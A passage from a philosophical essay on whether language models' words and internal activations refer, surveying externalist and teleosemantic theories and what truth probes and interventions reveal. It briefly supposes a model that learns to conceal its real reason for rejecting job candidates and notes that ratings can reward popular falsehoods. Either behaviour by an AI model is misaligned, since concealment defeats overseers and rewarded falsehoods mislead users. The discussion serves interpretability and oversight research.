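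Suppose that a model trained on the same article produces the same sentence. The model has received only strings of symbols, but people wrote those strings while using "Peano" to refer to Peano. Like Luke, the model has had no experience of Peano and has no access to the history of that usage. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the argument from form fails.

They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because a name's history secures reference only for members of the community that uses the name. To make the model's membership plausible, they describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the world. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and remarks about Peano. Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community. But Izzy also wants to get out, so anyone who thinks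 that reference depends on wants and intentions can accept that his words refer and still deny that the model's do.

### Externalism without the human conditions

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever say that Kripke's account as it stands does not fit neural networks. The bank's credit-scoring network took part in no naming ceremony, and it never intended to use a term the way its programmers did. They think ceremonies and intentions are how humans happen to meet a more general requirement. They start from the human case and remove human details until the account covers machines, but stop before it becomes empty.

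For the credit network, training takes the place of the naming ceremony. The network's output stands for high risk because people had labelled the old cases "high risk" or "low risk". Exactly what it stands for depends on details such as labelling errors. If a programmer mislabels customers A, B and C as high risk, the output might stand for high risk, or for being either high risk or one of those three.

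The scoring rule used in training might also slightly change which property a network's outputs stand for, because networks trained with different penalties will tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the network gives a customer who is high risk a probability of 0.001 of being so, instead of 0.01. The Brier score, a penalty based on squared errors, rises by less than 2%, while the log-loss penalty, −log₁₀ p, rises from 2 to 3, or by 50%. To settle which property the outputs stand for, Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content that gives the system's users the most knowledge.

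In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald object that this standard is too generous. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak would not be an English word.

### Copied words and new names

Lederman and Mahowald start their own account from photocopies. A photocopy of a page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the original page blew into a faulty copier. A program that prints words drawn at random from its training text also prints words that refer, since each is a copy of a word someone used. But if it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would be in that order only by chance.

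A modern model is different because its output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. If it were trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence lets even new sentences inherit meaning from the training text, without the model having any beliefs or intentions.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody in the training data used that name for him, the model can't have copied the reference. They also propose asking a model to draw a picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, which would not have existed before the model drew them.

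Lederman and Mahowald argue that the intentions of designers, users or readers don't explain how a model's new names refer. In favor of designers' intentions, a precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought of, and the reading still stands for that temperature because someone built the device to report temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could produce names that refer. They reject the user's intentions for a similar reason, since a random process might produce the same prompt. If the reader's intentions were enough, words formed by wind in the sand would refer too. They conclude that new names are some evidence that models have intentions of their own, in a sense of "intention" that requires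 no particular internal state.

In the Marion Starlight example, however, the text doesn't clearly single out Robespierre, because Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the guillotine with him. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, the most likely reason is that the model's processing had settled on him. In that case, an internal state determines what the word refers to, rather than getting its reference from the word. One could check this by training a probe to distinguish activations from texts about the two men and applying it where the new name occurs.

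### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack them.

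Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who thinks that an animal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else there can see this and takes her to have said something true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. If a model has no intentions, its word "bat" means neither the animal nor the cricket bat. On their view, people find the output useful because they treat it as if a competent speaker had written it.

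Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered a requirement of this kind. Small children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities, so any intention needed for reference must demand very little of the speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. By their definition, a speaker has implicit attitudes if it has internal units that correspond to things, the properties of these units vary systematically with the properties of the things, and the units explain what the speaker says. Whether a model meets this definition depends partly on its activations, which researchers can study. The maps of places and dates inside Llama models are some evidence of the correspondence, and Modell's experiment with release dates is some evidence that it affects the output.

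Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models fail the test partly because "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning it has. This is true only before attention adds information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word in BERT, an early transformer, formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models learn to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens. This argument is harder to answer, and whether it succeeds depends on how far training determines what a state is about.

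Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, a model trained on English* texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude, against Lederman and Mahowald, that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But people who speak English* can understand its sentences, so the example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible. It does show that the weights don't depend on which meaning the text has, which externalists already accept.

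### Oxygen, democracy and "here"

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against "naive externalism", the idea that a word's history is enough to fix its reference. History can explain why people on Earth use "water" for H2O and not for XYZ, because XYZ played no part in how they came to use the word. But it can't explain why they use it for H2O and not for oxygen, because whenever they were in contact with water, they were also in contact with oxygen.

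Chemists apply "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment, and they also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure H2O. An externalist might reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists' use of the word for pure H2O. Speakers would then have to defer to exactly the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that history alone could explain how they do that.

This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but less clearly one to the claim that a model can borrow reference. Whatever makes "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen had already done so before anyone trained a model. The model would only have to borrow that reference, as people who know no chemistry do. This leaves open what borrowing requires. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference does not need deference.

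Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject more of the externalist picture. They hold that people, not words, refer to things. A word prompts the hearer's mind to assemble a concept, and people understand each other because their individual mental languages overlap enough. They also think that externalists rely on convenient examples. It is hard to identify what the uses of "democracy" trace back to, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. Models also work with tokens rather than whole words. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", which nobody has used to refer to anything.

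Baggio and Murphy nevertheless see a problem with saying that a model's output has no connection with the world. If "Peano taught in Bologna" were not about Peano when a model produced it, the model would have got nothing wrong. They suggest that the sentence can be about Peano without the model or its words referring to him. This may be enough for checking a biography, where a human reader supplies the rest of the meaning, but it would not explain what a truth probe detects, because "Peano taught in Bologna" and its negation are about the same person but differ in truth.

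### From words to activations

All these arguments are about words that a model produces. A truth probe takes an activation as its input. A direction in activation space is not a word, and nobody introduced it as a name or passed it on. The word "Paris" in the test sentence refers to Paris, but the researcher typed it. The activation is an effect of that sentence, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye remark that not every effect represents its cause.

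To get from the reference of public words to the reference of internal states, we need a further premise, which I'll call the principle of inheritance: if a model acquired a state by learning from people's uses of a word, and that state now governs how the model handles the word, then the state refers to what the word refers to. The earlier examples of duplicate models, in which one model has states about H2O and the other has states about XYZ, rely on something like this principle.

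The premise is often plausible for people. Burge could infer what his patient believes from what "arthritis" means because the patient uses the word to say what he thinks. But even a person's words can differ in content from their thoughts. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker means. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report is about whichever kind the speaker meant, although nothing in her own mind settles which kind. A model might be in Sita's position with every word it produces.

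Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives reasons to distinguish linguistic content from mental content. Linguistic content depends on a language that already exists, so a user can rely on what others have established. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, and consumers, who rely on the producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use, and that this is enough for their words to have meaning. Mental content requires more, in particular a suitable training history, and Grindrod doubts that pretraining provides one.

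There is some tension in this position. Grindrod says a model can take part in a naming practice because it has stored the information that people associate with the name. If the stored information is about Aristotle, then at least one internal state is about him. If it is only about how people use the word "Aristotle", it is less clear why storing it means the model is using the name and not just imitating people who use it.

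Other writers say little about the premise. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that "having semantics" can mean producing words with content or having internal states with content, and makes no assumption about internal states. Søgaard proposes that chains of use naturally fix the reference of names, while a model's internal map of similarities fixes the reference of color words.

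| Source | Do a model's words refer? | Do its internal states inherit that reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Probably, if the model belongs to the speech community | Not discussed |
| *Making AI Intelligible* | Yes | Left for later work where a state never appears as output |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, by copying; new names are evidence of intentions | Intentions need no matching internal state |
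| Grindrod | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ostertag | Only if models have the right intentions or reference needs no deference | Not discussed |
| Baggio and Murphy | No, but the text can be about things | No, because models lack the necessary mental structures |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No |

If inheritance is true, the model's state at the end of "Paris is in France" is about Paris and France. A probe reading of 0.97 is then evidence that the model represents Paris as being in France, which is how researchers usually describe such results. If inheritance is false, the probe uses the model's activations to predict a property of the researcher's sentence, namely whether it is true, and that sentence gets its meaning from people. The model would resemble someone who accepts a sentence in a foreign language on good authority without knowing what it says. An overseer could still catch contradictions,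 but would be wrong to report that the model believes something about Paris.

The rule that Cappelen and Dever apply to the credit network gives content to a truth probe's reading of 0.97, but not to the model's activation. By that rule, the reading stands for truth because of the probe's training labels, and researchers didn't train the model on those labels. The designers' intentions don't give the activation content either, because nobody decided what a given direction in a model's activations should stand for in the way that a thermometer's maker decides what the marks on its scale stand for.

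Even if inheritance is true, a probe can't establish that a model's states are about anything. Baggio and Murphy ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences would be of any philosophical interest, however fluent it was, and they think the answer is obvious. Suppose the trails happened to match an ordinary archive letter for letter. A model trained on the trails and a model trained on the archive would be duplicates, with the same probe readings. According to the externalist, the archive model has states about Paris, while the trail model's states are about nothing. A researcher could tell the models apart only by finding out where their training text came from, which is easy for every real model.

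### Models that also take images and use tools

The octopus argument assumes that text is a system's only input, but leading models increasingly accept images too and act through tools such as web browsers. Images matter for a causal theory because they link a thing to an activation without a writer in between. If a model examines a new photograph of an elm and reports that its leaves are turning yellow, it adds information that no person supplied. In Evans's terms, it begins to look like a producer. Tools add a connection in the other direction, since a model that orders a book causes a particular book to move.

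Training on photographs would change some of the duplicate cases. Elms and beeches look different, so a model that had learned from photographs of both would probably have different activations if the two words were swapped. But water and XYZ look the same, so photographs would not make the activations of the Earth and Twin Earth models differ.

Models trained on images still depend on other people's words. Much of the link between images and words in their training comes from captions that people wrote, and no photograph shows what "democracy" means. Ostertag's problem also applies to photographs, because an elm's leaves and the light falling on them cause the photograph as much as the elm does. Some philosophers argue that neither images nor a body would be enough for reference unless training had given the model's states the function of tracking things in the world.

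A truth probe usually reads activations from written statements, so it matters whether a model uses the same states for text and for images. If the activation for the word "elm" were unrelated to the activations for pictures of elms, the pictures would be little evidence that the word's activation is about trees. If a probe trained on written statements about a scene also worked when the model received a photograph of the scene, that would be better evidence of a shared state. The photograph would also causally connect that state to the scene without relying on anyone's description.

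## Content fixed by what training selected for

The history of words may not settle what a direction in a model's activations is about, because nobody ever used the direction as a name. But the direction has its own history, since it exists only because training adjusted the model's weights. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what the state, or the system that produces or uses it, was shaped by selection to do. Philosophers developed these theories for animals, largely to explain how a mental state can be wrong.

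### Cats, foxes and popular myths

On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat in front of her is usually caused by a cat. One day a small fox causes the same belief. On the crude theory, the belief's content is then "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true, so Joan has made no mistake. This is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, named for the "or". The same problem arose in the earlier example of the brain region, which never erred if it detected faces-or-sockets.

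Truth probes raise the same problem. Suppose a direction separates familiar facts from obvious falsehoods but also puts a few popular myths on the "true" side. A researcher would like to report that the model mistakenly represents the myths as true. But the readings also fit the interpretation that the direction represents statements as "true or popular", in which case there are no errors.

Teleosemantics distinguishes what a thing does from what it is for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, Joan's state can have the function of carrying the information that a cat is present. If a fox sets it off, the state fails to perform that function, so misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

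### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond many of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet depends on what its visual state represents, and defenders of teleosemantics disagree about that.

Ruth Millikan starts from how the state is used. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer (the frog's visual system) to a consumer (the mechanism that controls the tongue). Its content is whatever must be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to favor it. Snapping fed frogs when there was food in front of them, so the state means "frog food here" and is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. The same approach works for signals between animals. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau discusses monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call,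 look up at another and look down at a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and that determines what each call means.

Karen Neander starts with what causes the state. A frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favored it for responding to nutrition. Selection favored it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her account the state represents those. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore isn't misrepresenting it, though it would be misrepresenting if brain damage made it snap at an experimenter's hand.

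| Proposal | The frog's state means | Pellet | Small edible moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food here | Mistake | Correct |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Mistake | Correct |
| Manolo Martínez | Roughly, a fly | Mistake | Mistake |

Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, imaginary creatures, as an objection to Millikan's theory. A mutation gives these otherwise color-blind creatures a pleasant inner state whenever they see red. They climb a hill every morning to enjoy the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favored the mutation only because it kept kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would approach a group of them if someone planted a red flag there.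 Millikan accepts that the state means "no snorf here". On Neander's theory, it represents red.

Fred Dretske defined a representation as a state with the function of indicating something, but he saw that this can leave open what the state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the low-oxygen mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they indicated correctly. Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list of nearby signals would then cover everything that sets off the state, so its content would be the distant thing. Critics dispute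 whether this solves the problem.

Nicholas Shea's theory is the easiest to apply to neural networks, because individual learning can supply the functions without evolution. For a system to have representations, it must produce some outcome in response to a range of inputs, which rules out a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilized that outcome. The system must also produce the outcome through internal components that carry information about relevant features of the environment or mirror their structure.

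Fodor doubted that functions help fix content, and Shapiro (2022), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, quotes his dismissal of "huffing and puffing and piling on the teleology". If the flies in a pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, then a frog that catches flies also catches small, dark, moving things, and its history fits either description. According to Artiga, in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, by far the most common reply is to ask which property was the target of selection. Elliott Sober explained the idea with a toy that sorts balls through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would get through and a large green one would not. Similarly, food of another color would have fed the frog, and a pellet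 would not have.

This test favors the view that the frog's visual state represents food rather than the food's appearance, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The frog's visual system responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, eat and reproduce. Selection favored the system for this whole sequence. Millikan and Neander disagree about which step fixes the content, and a truth direction in a language model has a similar sequence of effects.

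### Swampman and copied weights

If functions come from history, a thing without the right history has no functions. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical replica of Davidson formed by a chance collision of particles. Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning shaped Swampman's brain, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs or desires and perceives nothing, which many people find absurd.

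Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is mistaken, like the intuition people in 1700 might have had that there could be water without H2O. Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs but denies that this matters, because he offers teleosemantics as a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world. On Shea's theory, the problem is temporary, since Swampman's states could acquire functions once he started to learn or once they had helped keep him alive. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions in terms of what would contribute to an organism's fitness, whatever its past.

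In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss a "Swamp LLM", a model that matches a trained one by coincidence. For example, a model's random starting weights could equal the final weights of Llama-3-8B. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 128 billion.

Copied weights differ from Swampman, who in Davidson's story was not copied from him by any machine. A downloaded model contains its particular numbers because training produced them in the original. The copy is therefore more like a descendant, whose heart has the function of pumping blood because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The copy's states keep the functions they had in the original, at least until further training gives them new ones.

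The content of a small model's states is less clear when developers train it to imitate the output of a larger one. Training then selects the small model's states for matching the large model's answers, right or wrong. If the large model has states about Paris, the small model's states may also be about Paris, or they may only be about what the large model would write.

On these theories, two models with the same weights could differ in content because of how they got those weights, and a probe would give the same readings for both. This repeats the argument from duplicates, with training history in place of the liquid in the lakes. The facts that the probe misses are in the developers' records, but they are harder to obtain than the fact that a model's training text came from Earth, because companies publish little about the ratings and rewards they use.

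### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads to more Chinese words and never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding puzzle about language models the vector grounding problem, because these models compute with vectors instead of symbols. They point out that "grounding" can mean linking a word to a sensory image, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding or to an entry in a database. None of these links explains how anything comes to be about the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière concentrate on reference.

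*The Vector Grounding Problem* (published version, 2026) sets out two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must have an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information.

The relation may be indirect. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, and on this view a model trained on human text is one more link in the chain that connects people to uranium. This resembles Kripke's account of names, but Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to internal states and don't think such a chain is enough by itself.

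Their clearest case for the selection condition comes from post-training. Developers have people rank several answers to the same prompt, train a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model to score well on it. Accuracy is usually one of the criteria for ranking. Internal states that help produce accurate answers then persist because they carry information about the facts, which gives them the function of carrying that information. A model that often makes things up can still have such states, just as a faulty heart still has the function of pumping.

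Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough for a model to represent the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations. With 1,000 facts and 50 ways of wording each, a network could memorize 50,000 sentences, or it could store 1,000 facts and 50 patterns. Storing the facts separately from the patterns takes much less capacity, so training to predict text should favor it. They think this is most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as the board games on which researchers have trained small models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise reject the argument that models can't represent the world because developers train them only to predict words.

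Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but its task would still be to predict the next item in a recording, just as a language model predicts the next token. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody retrains the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

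Training a model on whether it succeeds would be different. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and other models whose training combines images, language and movement. Some internal states in these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that work.

One might object that this lets too many things have content. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide behavior successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately set a low standard for content. They point out that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges.

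Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, where selection acted on feeding and fleeing. Language models are selected for producing adequate text, so in Cojocariu's view their connection to the world derives from that of human raters. A long causal chain can't be the problem in itself, since people can think about uranium through one. The harder question is whether training selects for tracking the facts or only for tracking what people write and accept.

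### What predicting text selects for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses teleosemantics to reach the opposite conclusion from Coelho Mollo and Millière. It argues that the activations of a pretrained model represent statistics about what occurs together in text, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. It adds that a system may not need states about the world to be competent, at least at understanding.

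Work on how truth directions arise provides a test case for pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true and false statements linearly, which improved its predictions. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported this account.

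An example with invented numbers shows why the separation helps. Each text states where Ada was born and then where Ben was born. In 80% of texts, both towns are correct. In the rest, each town is a random choice from a list of 100. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the town that comes next. A lower loss is better.

| What the network uses | Probability of Ben's real birthplace, if Ada's was right | Probability of Ben's real birthplace, if Ada's was wrong | Average loss |
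|---|---|---|---|
| The memorized birthplaces only | 0.802 | 0.802 | 1.41 |
| Also whether the statement about Ada was right | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Both networks encode where Ben was born, but only one also registers the error about Ada. That network detects that the text is unreliable and stops predicting Ben's correct birthplace. This cuts the loss by about a third, so training favors a state that separates correct statements from incorrect ones.

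Suppose that Ada was born in York but every careful text gives Leeds. The best network for these texts puts "Ada was born in Leeds" on the "true" side, and its loss is the same as it would be if Leeds were correct. A network that put York there would have a higher loss. By Sober's test, pretraining selected this direction for agreeing with careful texts. Truth was only correlated with that agreement, as greenness was with smallness, because careful authors are usually right.

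The comparison with animals also counts against the view that the network's states represent what is true rather than what people write. The frog responds to small, dark, moving things as a means of getting food. If a network trained to predict text tracks the facts, it does so as a means of predicting what people write. Millikan holds that a state represents whatever benefits the system that uses it, which in the network's case is the text.

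This doesn't hold equally for all statements. Careful texts state that Ada was born in Leeds only because somebody recorded it, and a network can't work it out. But a network that can add will predict sums it never saw in training, such as 37 + 15. It succeeds because its internal process matches addition. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for pretraining is therefore much stronger for arithmetic and board games than for birthplaces and capitals, which make up most of the statements in truth datasets. For these statements, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* seems more accurate, if "co-occurrence statistics" can include which statements occur together as well as which words do.

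### Ratings and checked answers

*Are language models rational?* argues that states trained to fit text aren't beliefs, but it limits this argument to pretraining. A pretrained network's picture of the world could be wrong without being defective, as long as it helped to predict text. Fine-tuning can change this by rewarding truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the states are supposed to achieve.

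The same paper allows for other routes. A camera could make a model's states responsive to how things are, and developers could pretrain a model on text they chose because it was true. Text that just happened to be true would not be enough, because truth would then play no part in what the states are for. The paper also mentions that ratings pose a difficulty, because people reward what they believe to be true.

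*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* treats this difficulty as decisive, and Sober's test supports that view, because training on ratings alone selects for answers that raters accept. The model is rewarded when raters accept a false answer and goes unrewarded when they reject a true one. A frog gets no food from swallowing a pellet, but a model can earn as much reward for repeating a popular myth as for stating a fact.

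However, developers want accurate answers, so they ask raters to check facts. When users find errors in a model, developers change the training of the next one. Accuracy may therefore help explain which states survive over several generations of models, even though each individual reward depends on a rater's opinion. How much it explains would depend on how often errors are detected, and a myth that users and raters both believe would never be detected.

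Much post-training now also rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass tests, without anyone judging the individual answer. If the same direction helps a model earn rewards from raters, calculators and code tests, the one thing these sources have in common is that they usually accept correct answers. This resembles Dretske's remedy for the bacteria, where many routes lead to the same distant thing. It faces the same objection, since "accepted by a rater or passed by a program" also covers every case. In addition, no existing program can check most claims about history or medicine.

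A direction's function may depend on which stage of training counts. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, and because of cases like this, some philosophers define functions by recent selection. On that definition, post-training could give a new function to a direction built in pretraining, even without changing it, because selection can also preserve a trait by weeding out harmful variations. If post-training kept the direction because damaging it would have reduced reward, the direction now has a function connected with reward. If post-training never affected it, its function presumably still comes from predicting text. A probe that finds the same direction before and after post-training can't distinguish these histories.

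### What people use the model for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a system's function depends on the intentions of its designers, deployers and users rather than on its training history. On this view, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. Each component's function is whatever it contributes to that purpose.

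On this account, a component can have a function even if the engineers don't know what it does. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so forming plates was the minerals' function. As on the other theories, a state misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry. The abstract's main argument is that interpretability researchers want to explain how well a model does what people now use it for, but training may have shaped it for something else.

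The proposal would also give a Swamp LLM content as soon as someone used it. But it makes content depend on the user, which is awkward for probes. The same weights could run a reference service in one office and write fantasy novels in another, and a single direction might have the function of tracking truth only in the first. The purpose of the whole system also doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth. If the direction helps the chatbot answer well by tracking what encyclopedias contain, then its function is to track what encyclopedias contain rather than what is true.

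Lie detection raises a more serious problem. Suppose a model has learned to conceal its real reason for rejecting job candidates. No designer or user wanted the states that produce the concealment, so those states have no function of this kind and, on this account, apparently no content. An account based on training history handles this case better, because training may have rewarded the concealment without anyone intending it.

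In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant also gives the makers a role, but treats the whole language model as a scientific model, like a model of the climate. On this view, the language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, and does not represent the world directly. Its internal states could still have contents of their own.

### Three candidate contents

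The arguments about training leave three main candidates for what a truth direction represents about a statement. It could represent that the statement is true, that reliable authors assert it, or that raters would accept it. The table gives the reading each candidate predicts when the state functions properly. The chromosome example assumes a model trained on texts and ratings from 1940, when biologists thought human cells had 48 chromosomes, though they later counted 46.

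| Statement | True | Asserted by reliable authors | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact: "Paris is in France" | High | High | High |
| Falsehood that many people believe and experts reject: "People use only 10% of their brains" | Low | Low | High, unless raters look it up |
| Falsehood that experts believe: "Human cells have 48 chromosomes" | Low | High | High |
| Truth that nobody has written down: "4,127 × 3,689 = 15,224,503" | High | Low | Unclear, unless raters calculate |

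Most statements in the probe studies are either like the one in the top row or obviously false, and all three candidates agree on both kinds. The long multiplication separates truth from what authors have actually written. It doesn't separate truth from what reliable authors would assert after checking, because both predict a high reading. Only an error that the experts share would separate those two.

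These readings are harder to interpret because states can misrepresent. Suppose the model from 1940 gives a high reading for the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes. The direction may represent what reliable authors assert, in which case the reading is correct, or it may represent truth, in which case the model is wrong, as biologists were at the time. A theory on which states can be wrong has to allow both explanations. The model couldn't have done better either way, because no text from 1940 contained the right number.

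The myth about brains is more useful because modern models are trained on plenty of text that corrects it. A researcher could first check that the model has the right information, for instance by asking it to answer a neurology exam question. If the direction still gave a high reading for the myth, it would not be reflecting that information, which would suggest that its function is to track what raters accept rather than what is true. A low reading would be evidence that the direction doesn't track popular acceptance, but it could still track either truth or expert opinion.

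Training records could add evidence about what training selected for that readings of a model's internal states can't. Truth becomes a better candidate if raters had to look up every claim, or if most rewards came from programs that check answers. If raters went by first impressions, a better candidate is whatever raters would accept.

The correct content may also be missing from the table. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly or wholly alien contents, because the pressures that shaped their states differ so much from those that shaped ours. A direction might track a property that improved predictions and rewards but that people have no word for. That property could match truth on every statement in a researcher's dataset even if "true" is only the closest English word for it.

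## What interventions on activations can show

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it can't show whether the model relies on the property the probe detects. Researchers can test this by changing an activation while the model runs and recording what happens to the output. Such interventions have provided good evidence that models use some of the information probes find. They are weaker evidence about what that information represents because, like probes, they deal only with the model's internals.

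### Harding's three conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives a test for each of three conditions on representation. One condition is that the activations carry information about the property, which a probe shows if it succeeds on new inputs. The probe's loss also gives a lower bound on the amount of information. For example, if half the statements are true, each label carries 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations supply at least 0.8 bits of it.

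The model must also use the information for its task. Harding would test this by making an activation less informative about the property, leaving other properties alone, and checking that the output gets worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention would have damaged information about tense. Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode an activation, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for the property less certain.

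Finally, the activation must be able to misrepresent. To test this, we can take an input the model gets wrong, move the activation towards the correct label and see whether the output improves. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. Moving the activation towards "noun" should then make the model classify the sentence as grammatical.

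Truth probes meet the information condition for simple statements. Experiments that edit a game-playing model's internal representation of the board, or shift the activations for statements along a truth direction, give evidence about whether the model uses the information. Steering a model towards truthful answers comes closest to testing misrepresentation, but it pushes every activation towards "true", including those for false answers, which a real correction would push towards "false".

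Harding defines all three conditions relative to a task that the researcher chooses. *Representation in large language models* objects that this relativity makes claims about representation much less general. It also points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success. For example, an animal that flees from every rustle survives, even though it is usually wrong about predators.

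### Editing a game board

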